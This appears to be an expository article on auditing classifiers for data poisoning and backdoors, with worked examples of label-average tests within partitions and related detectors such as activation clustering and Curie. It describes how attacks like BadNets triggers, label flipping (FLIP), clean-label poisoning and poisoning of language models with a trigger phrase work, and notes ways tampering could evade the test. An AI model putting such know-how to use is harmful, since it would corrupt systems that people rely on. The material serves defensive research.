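# Detecting compromised classifiers from label averages within data partitions and from disagreement between kernels

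## What a compromised classifier is, and what an auditor can check

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or stop sign or speed-limit sign for a photograph. Developers build one by collecting examples, giving each a label (the name of its class), and running a training procedure that adjusts the program's weights (its internal numbers) until its outputs mostly match the labels. A classifier is compromised if an attacker has altered its training data, labels or weights to make it err in a way the attacker chose. The dangerous kind keeps its normal accuracy on ordinary inputs and errs only on inputs the attacker picks.

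An auditor (whoever inspects the classifier) can use two statistical checks to look for tampering. One compares the average label within parts of the data with the average expected from clean data. The other looks for places where different measures of similarity give different estimates of the label. How much either check can detect depends on the kind of tampering and on which labels the auditor can obtain.

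### The stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built what has become the standard example. They took a public set of 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made copies of some stop-sign photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained a network on the enlarged set. The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network's output was "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

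This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Poisoning means altering part of the training data or its labels to change the trained classifier. The hidden rule that Gu and colleagues planted is a backdoor, the yellow square is its trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants inputs with the trigger to receive. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of those inputs that receive the target label. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain that the network comes to rely on the square because it is easy to learn and is the only thing in a picture of a stop sign that supports the label "speed limit".

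Objects other than a yellow square can also serve as triggers. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug against systems that locate objects in images. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports that a traffic cone, at several positions along a real road, activated a backdoor in software that finds lane markings. A trigger must not change the input's true label. For example, a stop sign with a note on it is still a stop sign to any driver. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) states this condition formally as $h^*(\mathrm{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$, where $h^*$ gives the true label of an input and $\mathrm{patch}(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added.

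### Tampering with only the images, only the labels, or neither

The stop-sign attack changes both the image and its label, so anyone who looks through the training set will eventually find a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Attackers have therefore looked for ways to avoid changing both.

A clean-label attack changes inputs that already belong to the target class, here genuine speed-limit signs, and leaves their correct labels alone. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) note in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* that such attacks are harder to detect by inspecting the training data, but also generally harder to carry out. A network can recognise a speed-limit sign without a yellow square, so training does little to make it learn the square. Goldblum and colleagues describe how attackers can first distort the images to make their real content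 harder to learn. Even so, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), attackers who leave labels alone must poison a larger share of the data and still succeed less often.

Label flipping changes labels and leaves every input untouched. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) shows that it can plant a working backdoor as well as degrade a classifier. Corrupting 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8%. The method, FLIP, begins with a conventional backdoor. The attacker privately trains "expert" models on images that carry the trigger and records how the weights change during training. The victim receives only clean images, and an optimisation searches for labels on them that would push a new model's weights along the same path. The last step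 rounds those labels into flips.

Some flips also involve classes other than the two the attack is meant to confuse. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) counted the flips in an attack meant to make a classifier label trucks as deer. Of 1,500 flips, 1,297 were on truck images and 1,209 carried the label "deer". An auditor who examined only trucks would have missed 203 altered labels.

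An attacker can also compromise a classifier without changing its training data. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey attacks that edit the weights of a finished model before the victim downloads it, and some that flip a single bit in the memory of the machine that runs it. They point out that such tampering may leave no clear signature in the training data.

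### Why clean accuracy misses a backdoor

A backdoored classifier can pass the natural acceptance test, which is to run it on labelled examples that were not used in training and accept it if enough answers are right. Gu and colleagues gave their imaginary customer this test, and their backdoored networks passed. On clean images, the network without a backdoor was right 90.0% of the time, the one with the yellow-square backdoor 89.3%, and one triggered by a picture of a flower 90.2%.

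The definitions make this unsurprising. In the notation of Abbasi and colleagues, for a classifier $f$, an operation $T$ that adds the trigger, and a target class $t$:

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t].$$

Clean accuracy (CA) is the accuracy over test inputs $x$ with true labels $y$, and ASR is the attack success rate. The values of $f$ on triggered inputs affect only ASR, so an attacker can push ASR towards 100% without changing CA. If a small share $\pi$ of the test set is triggered inputs, the measured accuracy is $(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{CA} + \pi A_T$, where $A_T$ is the accuracy on triggered inputs. This is at most $\pi$ below CA. For example, if one test photograph in a thousand shows a sign with a yellow note, the backdoor lowers measured accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice.

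Manoj and Blum show that a network can learn the attacker's extra rule without performing worse elsewhere. In their setting, a learner with enough spare capacity can fit the true rule on ordinary inputs and the attacker's rule on triggered ones, with no error on the training set and little on clean test data. They also find that the attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but these can be a vanishingly small share of the training set.

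Experiments on much larger systems support this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough at every size to make a trigger phrase produce gibberish. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These models generate text rather than sort inputs into classes, so the figure does not apply to a traffic-sign classifier, but it does suggest that an average over a whole training set is a poor way to detect poison.

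*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates poisoning attacks that degrade the whole model from those that target a small set of inputs. Ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal the first, cruder kind.

In the traffic-sign results, average accuracy on clean images barely changed, but accuracy on individual classes did. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% in the honest network to 82.9% in the yellow-square network and 76.3% in one whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. Accuracy on warning signs rose slightly in both compromised networks. The drop may be a side effect of the attack on its target class or ordinary variation between training runs, and a comparison with only one honest network can't show which. To see such a shift, an auditor has to examine parts of the data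 separately.

### Which labels the auditor can average

An auditor could average the labels in the training set, the classifier's answers on clean inputs, or its answers on live traffic. The calculation is the same, but different people can do it in each case, and they might find different kinds of tampering.

Whoever trains the classifier or pays for the data can inspect the training labels. A customer who downloads a finished model usually can't, and Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that this situation is becoming more relevant as people build on large pre-trained models. For an auditor who has the training set, it is the most promising place to look. The stop-sign attack puts "speed limit" labels on pictures that mostly look like stop signs, so the share of "stop" labels falls within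 a group of such pictures. Label flipping has the same effect, though FLIP spreads part of the change over other classes. In a clean-label attack every label is right, so a search for wrong labels finds nothing. The share of each class in a group can still change if the altered images are grouped with images of another class, which depends on how the auditor forms the groups. An edit to the weights leaves the training labels unchanged.

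Anyone who can query the classifier and has some trusted inputs can collect its answers on clean inputs. This is the easiest audit to arrange, but probably the least useful against a backdoor. A backdoored classifier that behaves normally on clean inputs leaves these answers almost unchanged, and dividing the inputs more finely does not make the backdoor detectable. The auditor can only look for side effects, such as the possible drop on speed-limit signs. The audit is more promising against attacks that use no trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the answers on an entire subgroup of ordinary inputs. If the subgroup were stop signs at night, clean night photographs would reveal the errors, provided the auditor had separated them from the rest.

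The operator holds the classifier's answers on live traffic, so an outside auditor would need the operator's records. Live traffic includes triggered inputs however the backdoor was inserted, but only once the attacker starts to use it, when the harm may already be done. The true labels are also missing, so the auditor can only compare how often each answer occurs with how often it should. Suppose 2,000 live images fall in one group and ten of them show a stop sign with the sticker. Even if all ten are classified as "speed limit", the share of "speed limit" answers rises by half a percentage point, and a new road with more speed-limit signs could have the same effect. An attacker who needs the backdoor only once would barely change the average. Pichler and colleagues treat whether a particular input carries a trigger as a separate problem from whether the model has a backdoor.

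### The terms of the two checks

A partition divides the data into non-overlapping parts called cells. For example, sorting photographs into day, dusk and night gives three cells. The cell label average is the mean label in a cell or, with several classes, the share of each class. If 50 of 200 night photographs are labeled "stop", the stop share at night is 25%. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, a review of how statisticians handle differences between groups, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) caution that a partition is only one way to represent variation. The groups need not exist in nature, and an analyst who uses the same data to form groups and to test them will find differences that are not there.

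A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Two photographs of the same stop sign might score 0.95, while a stop sign and a warning sign might score 0.2. The kernel's bandwidth is how far apart two inputs can be and still score as similar.

The remaining terms come from hypothesis testing. A null hypothesis is the claim that nothing unusual is going on, for instance that a coin is fair. The p-value is the probability, if that claim is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses about 1% of the time, so nine heads has a p-value of about 0.01. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that a test flags. Five alarms on a hundred honest classifiers is a rate of 5% per classifier, which differs from 5% per training image. Pichler and colleagues observe that papers on almost all defences report results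 only on backdoored models, so a reader cannot tell how often those defences would flag a clean one.

The label-average check divides the data into cells and compares the average label in each cell with the clean expectation, the average that untampered data would have there. The auditor usually estimates this expectation from a clean reference set, which is labelled data they have reason to trust. The null hypothesis is that nobody has tampered with the labels in the cell, and the auditor flags the cell for inspection if the p-value is very small.

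The kernel check estimates the label at each input several times from the labels of similar inputs, using a different kernel or bandwidth each time. The kernel disagreement is the spread between these estimates. Flipping the labels of five of an input's ten nearest neighbours can shift an average over those ten by fifty percentage points, but an average over the nearest thousand by only half a point. A small pocket of altered labels can therefore show up as a gap between the narrow and wide estimates.

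Two of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues list are related to the checks described here. One clusters training data to isolate backdoored examples, and the other, for network intrusion detection, measures how much the predictions of several models vary. No published detector appears to combine cell label averages with kernel disagreement. Pichler and colleagues prove that, outside very small data domains, detection requires some assumption about the attacker, so such a detector could not work against every possible backdoor.

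## The label-average test, step by step

The label-average test uses standard tests for proportions to compare suspect labels with trusted ones in each cell of the partition. The numbers in the worked example and the table below are calculations, not experimental results.

Suppose every label is 0 or 1, for instance 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for any other sign. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into cells without looking at the suspect labels.
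2. For each cell $k$, estimate the clean expectation $m_k$ by averaging the $r_k$ labels that the clean reference set has there.
3. Compute $a_k$, the average of the $n_k$ suspect labels in the same cell.
4. Divide the gap $a_k - m_k$ by the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. Call the result $z_k$.
5. Combine the $z_k$ from all the cells into one number.
6. Flag the dataset if that number exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, and inspect the cells with the largest gaps.

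### Fixing the cells first

Bi and colleagues warn that an auditor who draws the cells after looking at the suspect labels can find differences that are due only to chance. The problem is worse if an attacker chose some of those labels, because the attacker's choices then influence where the auditor draws the cells.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* measured how much the choice of features matters for a related check, which scores each image by the share of its nearest neighbours that carry a different label. The attack relabelled dogs as cats. AUROC, the measure of success, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing. The check scored 0.546 on features from a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without any of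 the labels. When the first network was trained on clean labels instead, the check scored 0.995, so the poisoned labels caused the low score, not the network. Training on the poisoned labels moves the features of the relabelled dogs closer to those of the real cats. A cell drawn from those features would then contain both, all labelled "cat", and its average would look normal.

An auditor can partition the data in a way that changes to the labels cannot affect. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence by Levine and Feizi that trains a separate classifier on each part of such a partition, so that one altered label can influence only one classifier. The defence is meant to guarantee predictions rather than find tampering, but the auditor needs the same kind of partition. Clustering the inputs on features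 derived without the suspect labels would also produce one.

### Standardising the gap

A gap of six percentage points means little in a cell of 20 labels and a great deal in a cell of 4,000. The auditor therefore divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance gap:

$$z_k = \frac{a_k - m_k}{\sqrt{m_k(1-m_k)\left(\dfrac{1}{n_k}+\dfrac{1}{r_k}\right)}}.$$

The $1/n_k$ term accounts for chance variation in the suspect labels, and the $1/r_k$ term accounts for the error in estimating $m_k$ from a finite reference set. If the auditor knows $m_k$ exactly, the $1/r_k$ term disappears.

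The remaining step uses an old tool of factory quality control. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, applies it to a plant whose silicon wafers used to have a defect rate of at most 10%. After a change of process, 26 of 200 wafers were defective, which gives $z = 1.41$. The threshold for a 5% test for an increase only is 1.645, so the rise could be chance, though the handbook adds that the new process may still be worse. The formula approximates with the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the handbook's rule is that $n m$ and $n(1-m)$ should both be at least 5. A cell with a clean expectation of 0.10 therefore needs at least 50 labels, and one with 0.01 needs at least 500.

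If the auditor has to estimate $m_k$, the test can fail in cells where nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose the reference set has 50 labels in a cell and none is a 1. The formula then gives $m_k = 0$ and a standard error of zero, so a single honest 1 among the suspect labels makes $z_k$ infinite. The usual remedy, given in Emory University's *Hypothesis Tests for Proportions (Two Samples)*, is to compute the standard error from the pooled proportion, which is the share of ones in both samples together.

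For cells with very few 1s, it is better to drop the approximation. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, use an exact test that works like tossing a coin. If both samples are the same size and nobody has tampered with either, each 1 in the cell is equally likely to have come from the suspect or the reference sample. Eight 1s from the suspect sample and one from the reference sample are like eight heads in nine tosses. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, happens about 4% of the time.

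### An attack on one cell out of twenty

In this example, 8,000 binary labels are split into 20 cells of 400. One cell has a clean expectation of 0.10, so about 40 of its labels should be ones. The attacker changes 24 of its zeros to ones and changes nothing else, which raises the cell's average from about 0.10 to about 0.16.

If the auditor knows that $m_k$ is 0.10, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90/400} = 0.015$ and $z_k = 0.06/0.015 = 4.0$. Testing 20 cells gives 20 chances of a false alarm, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. A 5% rate for the whole dataset allows 0.25% per cell, which puts the threshold at about 3.02 in either direction. The attacked cell's $z_k$ of 4.0 exceeds this. The exact probability of 64 or more ones in an honest cell is about 0.00013. That is four times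 what the normal approximation gives but still a tenth of the 0.00125 allowed in that direction, so an exact test also flags the cell.

The attack moves the average over the whole dataset by 24/8,000, or 0.003. If the overall mean is 0.5 and we treat the labels as one random sample, the standard error is 0.0056, so the shift is about half a standard error, which is too small to detect.

However, the auditor usually doesn't know $m_k$ and has to estimate it. With 400 clean labels in the cell, the variance doubles and $z_k$ falls to $4.0/\sqrt{2} = 2.83$, which is below the threshold of 3.02, so the test misses the attack. (The pooled standard error gives an even lower value, 2.52.) An auditor who had decided beforehand to look only for too many labels of 1 could use a threshold of 2.81, and the test would just detect the attack. Making that decision after seeing the data would defeat the purpose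 of the threshold. Otherwise, the auditor needs about 530 clean labels in this cell to reach 3.02, and more to reach it reliably.

Most reference sets are smaller than the data they check. If the auditor had only 2,000 trusted labels, or 100 per cell, to check the 8,000 suspect ones, $z_k$ would be 1.79. Donoho and Kipnis find the same penalty for estimating the baseline. In large tables with plenty of counts per category, replacing a known baseline with a second sample of equal size doubles the squared size of the smallest detectable change. The penalty is larger in sparse tables. With a known baseline, a test based on the smallest p-value eventually detects changes of any strength in their model, but with an estimated baseline their test fails below a certain strength.

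### Combining the cells

The Bonferroni rule uses only the largest absolute $z_k$. The main alternative is to compare the sum of squares, $\sum_k z_k^2$, with a chi-square distribution. For 20 cells and a 5% false positive rate per dataset, the threshold is 31.4 if the auditor knows the clean expectations.

The largest value is the better statistic when one cell has changed. In the example above, with $m_k$ known, it would detect the attack about 84% of the time, compared with about 65% for the sum of squares, which also includes the random variation of the other 19 cells. Neither figure is 100% because the number of honest ones in the cell varies around 40.

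When the change is spread over many cells, the sum of squares detects it more often than the largest value does. Suppose all 20 cells have an expectation of 0.10 and the attacker moves each average by one standard error, which takes six flips per cell. The sum of squares then catches the attack about 78% of the time, against 35% for the largest value. But if all the flips go the same way, the average over the whole dataset shifts by 0.015, about 4.5 of its standard errors, so the auditor can detect the attack without cells. The sum of squares is therefore most useful when many cells move, some up and some down.

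Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, showed how the comparison changes as the number of cells grows. If one of $p$ cells has changed, the sum of squares detects it only when its $z$ is on the order of $p^{1/4}$, while the largest value detects it when $z$ is about $\sqrt{2\log p}$. For 20 cells these are 2.1 and 2.4, but the first is only a rate and omits a constant factor, so such a small difference isn't meaningful. For 10,000 cells they are 10 and 4.3. The sum of squares is close to the best possible test if at least about $\sqrt{p}$ cells have changed (100 of the 10,000), and the largest value is best if at most about $p^{1/4}$ have (10 of the 10,000).

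Between those limits a method called higher criticism does better than either. It looks for too many smallish p-values, even if none is striking alone. Among 1,000 honest cells about ten should have a p-value below 0.01. Forty would be suspicious, although Bonferroni would ignore every one that was above 0.00005. Donoho and Kipnis sort the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, write $\pi_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th, and take the maximum over the smaller ones of

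$$\sqrt{N}\,\frac{i/N-\pi_{(i)}}{\sqrt{\pi_{(i)}(1-\pi_{(i)})}}.$$

The forty p-values would make this about 9.5. An auditor who has exact p-values instead of $z$ scores can still choose between the two simpler rules. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) relates the sum of squares to Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, and relates the largest $z$ to Bonferroni's rule, which uses the smallest p-value.

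The largest value suits poisoning aimed at one kind of input, and it also shows which part of the data to inspect. An auditor who is unsure which test to use can run both at 2.5% each. This raises the thresholds only slightly, to 3.23 for the largest value and 34.2 for the sum.

### More than two classes

With several classes, the cell label average becomes a list of shares, $a_{kc}$ for class $c$ in cell $k$, and so does the clean expectation, $m_{kc}$. The auditor can compare the whole list at once with

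$$X_k^2 = \frac{1}{1/n_k+1/r_k}\sum_c \frac{(a_{kc}-m_{kc})^2}{m_{kc}},$$

which has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are classes. With two classes it equals $z_k^2$. The other way is to compute a separate $z$ for each class in each cell and correct for all the comparisons. Ten classes in 20 cells make 200 comparisons and raise the threshold from 3.02 to 3.66.

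The separate scores are usually better against an attack with a single target class. Suppose that in one cell "deer" should make up 10% of 400 labels and "truck" 50%, and the attacker changes 24 "truck" labels to "deer". If the auditor knows the clean shares, the score for "deer" detects this about 63% of the time, while $X_k^2$ detects it about 49% of the time with the same correction for 20 cells. Real attacks can be very concentrated. In the dog-to-cat attack of *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, 1,499 of the 1,500 altered labels were "cat". The truck-to-deer attack was less concentrated, so the auditor should not check only one class.

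### How small a change the test can find

The power of a test is the probability that it catches a real change. If the attacker flips a fixed number of zeros, the cell's average moves by a fixed amount $\delta$ and keeps its old random variation. To exceed a threshold $t$ with 80% probability, $z_k$ must therefore centre on $t + 0.84$, since a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. The smallest detectable share of changed labels is

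$$\delta_{\min} = (t+0.84)\sqrt{m_k(1-m_k)\left(\frac{1}{n_k}+\frac{1}{r_k}\right)}.$$

In the 20-cell example with $m_k$ known, the change detectable with 80% power is $(3.02+0.84)\times 0.015$, or about 5.8% of the cell (23 of 400 labels). If $m_k$ is estimated from 400 reference labels, this rises to 8.2%, or 33 labels. The test is most sensitive in nearly pure cells. At a clean expectation of 0.5, the attacker could change 9.7% of the cell before the test reached 80% power, even if the auditor knew the expectation exactly.

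Cell size has two opposing effects. In the table, the total is always 8,000 labels, the auditor knows that the clean expectation is 0.10 in every cell, and all the flips are in one cell.

| Cells | Labels per cell | Threshold for $z$ | Flips needed for 80% power | Share of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 1.96 | 75 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2.58 | 41 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 400 | 3.02 | 23 | 5.8% |
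| 80 | 100 | 3.42 | 13 | 12.8% |
| 160 | 50 | 3.60 | 9 | 18.9% |

Smaller cells let the auditor detect attacks with fewer flips, because the threshold rises slowly as cells shrink, while the random variation in a cell's count of ones falls with the square root of its size. This works only if the flips stay in one cell. If the auditor splits the attacked cell of 400 into four parts and six flips land in each, every part has a $z$ of 2.0 against a threshold of 3.42, and the test misses an attack it would probably have caught in the larger cell. The ideal cell covers exactly the inputs the attacker chose, but the auditor does not know which inputs those are.

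The last row of the table is also too optimistic. Its cells just satisfy the handbook's rule of five expected ones, but that rule is too lax for a threshold as extreme as 3.60. An exact calculation gives about a 15% chance that at least one of the 160 honest cells exceeds the threshold, instead of the intended 5%. With an exact test, the auditor would need about 12 flips rather than 9.

Known attacks are much larger than these limits. The dog-to-cat attack placed 1,416 of its flips on dog images, about 28% of the dogs in the training set. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues added mislabelled points to one cluster of inputs at a time. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, they added as many poisoned images as the cluster had genuine ones. The five worst-hit clusters lost 33 percentage points of accuracy on average, while the error rate elsewhere rose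 by about 1.4 points. If a cluster has 120 genuine images and the attacker's label should have a 10% share, adding 120 poisoned images raises that share to 55% and makes $z$ about 23 with $m_k$ known. If the auditor's cell held 480 genuine images, including these 120, $z$ would still be about 15. However, these attackers were not trying to evade a label-average test, so these figures don't show how little poison a careful attacker would need.

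### Assumptions

The reference labels must be trustworthy. If the attacker can also alter 6% of the reference labels in the same cell, the expected gap disappears. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set as a possible way around their proof that certain learning methods cannot resist subpopulation attacks. They add that collecting one takes careful work and some knowledge of which groups an attacker might choose. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* the defender has no trusted labels, so the label-average test cannot run.

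The suspect and reference inputs must also come from the same distribution, at least within each cell. Distributions often shift without any tampering, and such a shift can change a cell's average label. Suppose a cell contains daytime photographs, 5% of which have the label 1, and night photographs, 25% of which do. If a quarter of the reference photographs were taken at night, the clean expectation is 0.10. If 55% of the suspect photographs were taken at night, their average is 0.16, the same as in the attack, even though nobody has changed a label.

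The formula for the standard error also requires the labels to be independent, and labels of video frames are not. If the 400 labels in each cell come from 100 signs filmed for four frames each, and all four frames of a sign share a label, the true standard error is twice what the formula gives. An honest cell then exceeds the threshold of 3.02 about 13% of the time, and at least one of 20 honest cells does so about 94% of the time. The auditor can keep one frame per sign, or count signs instead of frames.

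Finally, the tampering must be concentrated in a few cells and must change the labels mostly in one direction. If the 24 flips were spread evenly over the 20 cells, they would move each average by only about 0.003, which is too little to detect. A cell's average does not change at all if the attacker flips as many ones to zeros as zeros to ones within it. This is the weakest of the four assumptions because it depends on the attacker's behaviour, which the auditor cannot control.

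### Learning the differences instead of fixing the cells

A fixed partition works poorly if its cells do not match the tampering. One alternative is to let a program search the data for the difference. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) develops such a test for a classifier that gives a probability for each class. The test checks whether those probabilities match the real frequencies of the labels, which accuracy alone does not show.

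Chen and Lei start from labelled examples that were not used to train the classifier. For each input, they draw an artificial label at random from the classifier's own probabilities. This gives two pairs per input, one with the real label and one with the artificial label. If the classifier's probabilities are right, the real and artificial pairs follow the same distribution. They then train a second classifier, the distinguisher, on part of the data to tell real pairs from artificial ones. On the remaining data, they compute $T$, the share of all comparisons between a real and an artificial pair in which the distinguisher gives the artificial pair the higher score. This is the distinguisher's AUROC, so a value near 0.5 means that it separates the pairs about as well as chance.

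No trained classifier matches reality perfectly, so a test for a perfect match would reject every one given enough data. The auditor therefore sets a tolerance $\delta$ (here a distance from 0.5, not the share of changed labels as above) and rejects the classifier only if $T$ exceeds $0.5+\delta$ by more than chance would explain. The distinguisher must be tested on examples it was not trained on, and the simple way to ensure this is to split the data in half. Chen and Lei prove that the auditor can instead use cross-fitting if small changes in the data barely affect the distinguisher. In cross-fitting, each part of the data serves once as the test set while the distinguisher trains on the rest.

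With a nominal false positive rate of 5% per classifier, the cross-fitted test rejected between 3.6% and 5.2% of correct classifiers in simulations, depending on the sample size. It was also more powerful than the version that splits the data, and both were more powerful than GRASP, a test from 2024. Power depends heavily on the choice of distinguisher. When only five of 200 input variables affected the label, a distinguisher designed to pick out a few relevant variables was clearly more powerful than two general-purpose ones.

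Chen and Lei also tried the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two standard methods, a random forest and XGBoost, had an accuracy of 95%. The smallest tolerance at which the test stopped rejecting was 0.12 for the random forest and only 0.014 for XGBoost, so XGBoost's probabilities appeared much closer to the true probabilities. However, this comparison may favor XGBoost, because the distinguisher was also an XGBoost model and might miss errors that such models tend to make. The reported tolerance is a lower bound on the true difference, so a weak distinguisher makes a classifier look better than it is.

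None of these experiments involves a poisoned classifier, and the test is not well suited to finding a small pocket of errors. The classifier in the 20-cell example is right everywhere except in one-twentieth of the inputs, where it gives class 1 a probability six points too high. By an inequality that Chen and Lei use, even a perfect distinguisher could raise $T$ above 0.5 by at most 0.0015. The better of the two honest MNIST classifiers needed a tolerance of 0.014, about nine times that difference, so a test with that tolerance would miss the errors. The test adapts to errors of unknown shape, but its final statistic averages over all the inputs, so a small pocket of errors barely changes it, just as it barely changes the overall mean of the labels.

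An auditor could adapt the method to check training labels by replacing the artificial pairs with the suspect data and the real pairs with the clean reference set. Chen and Lei do not test this use. The adaptation would lose a useful feature of their design, in which both sets contain exactly the same inputs. With two separate collections, the distinguisher could succeed by detecting a difference in camera or season, and the auditor would have to rule that out before attributing its success to the labels.

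## Dividing the data and choosing the features

The label-average test needs a partition that keeps similar inputs together and a clean expectation for each cell. Few published methods have both. Most divide the data, measure something other than the average label, and compare the result with a substitute for the clean expectation, such as a cell's expected size. The methods also differ in their feature space, the numerical representation used to measure how similar two inputs are. Recent experiments suggest that, for label flipping, the choice of feature space matters more than the choice of statistic.

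### Splitting each class by the network's activations

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, developed a method that needs no trusted data. They reasoned that a backdoored network gives the same answer to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a yellow square, but for different reasons. The difference should show in the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for each input. The method has four steps:

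1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Within each class, compress the activations to ten numbers per image and split the images into two groups with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
4. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison. The average label can't show whether there is, since all the images in a class carry the same label. Chen and colleagues tried three other measurements. The first is the size of the smaller group. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, while poisoned classes split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. The second is the silhouette score, which is high when each point is much closer to its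 own group than to the other. The third, exclusionary reclassification, removes a group, trains a new network on everything else and uses it to classify the removed images. If the network assigns more of them to some other class than to their labelled class, the group is probably poison.

On MNIST's handwritten digits with 10% poison, the split separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, while the same clustering on raw pixels was 58.6% accurate. On traffic signs, the split was perfect when 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned.

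Deciding which groups were poison was harder. A clean class of fours split 70/30 and a poisoned class of warning signs split 71/29, so a size limit that separated them would have almost no margin for error. The warning signs had a silhouette score of 0.09 both with and without poison. Only reclassification separated poisoned from clean groups by a wide margin in all ten classes that Chen and colleagues compared. They divided the number of removed images classified under their own label by the number classified under the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

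None of these measurements uses a clean expectation. The size check instead assumes that clean classes split evenly, and the silhouette check uses a fixed threshold, though Chen and colleagues suggest setting it from trusted data if any exists. Reclassification uses the predictions of a network trained on the remaining data. It is the closest of the three to the label-average test, because it compares the labels in a cell with the labels its inputs should have. It could fail if the remaining data contained enough poison for the new network to learn the same backdoor.

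### Adding the label as a coordinate

Laishram and Phoha (2016) designed an older method, *Curie*, which partitions the inputs without using their labels. It is meant to protect support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. They were concerned with systems such as biometric logins, which retrain on incoming data and so give an attacker repeated chances to add mislabelled examples.

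Curie first groups the inputs with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of any shape. It then adds the label to each input as an extra coordinate, with the value 0 for one class and a large weight $\omega$ for the other. It computes each input's average squared distance to the members of its cluster and deletes the inputs whose average has an unusually high z-score.

Their definitions imply a simple formula for that distance:

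$$d(x) = g(x) + \omega^2 q(x).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the average squared distance without the label coordinate, and $q(x)$ is the share of the cluster whose label differs from that of $x$. Curie therefore uses the cell label average, although Laishram and Phoha do not describe it that way. Suppose a cluster has 100 inputs that all had the same label before an attacker flipped five of them. Then $q$ is 0.95 for the flipped inputs and 0.05 for the rest, so a large weight on the label coordinate gives the flipped inputs a much larger average squared distance.

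The majority label of the cluster replaces the clean expectation. This works only if honest clusters are nearly pure and the attacker controls a minority of each. If a cluster's honest labels are half zeros and half ones, $q$ is 0.5 for every input, so the label coordinate can't separate the inputs. If the attacker's labels are the majority, the formula gives the honest inputs the higher scores. The label-average test with trusted labels has neither problem, because it compares the cluster's label average with the average that cluster should have.

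Laishram and Phoha tested Curie on 2,500 images of handwritten zeros and ones, adding up to 125 poisoned images optimised to do the most damage. With all 125, Curie raised the classifier's accuracy from 85.1% to 99.0%. On unpoisoned data, it lowered accuracy only from 99.2% to 99.0%. With three digits and 125 poisoned images, it raised accuracy from 91.8% to 96.1%, still short of the 97.8% on clean data. Zeros and ones look very different even as raw pixels, so these clusters were probably much purer than those of most real datasets. The results include the retrained classifier's accuracy but not the number of honest images that Curie deleted.

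### Comparing label distributions after removing the trigger

In *DATAELIXIR*, Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023) look at how an image's label changes when they remove the trigger. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures back into clear ones. Adding noise to a poisoned bird picture destroys the trigger, a small patch that made a network call the bird an airplane. The generator then restores the bird but not the patch, because it learned from pictures without one.

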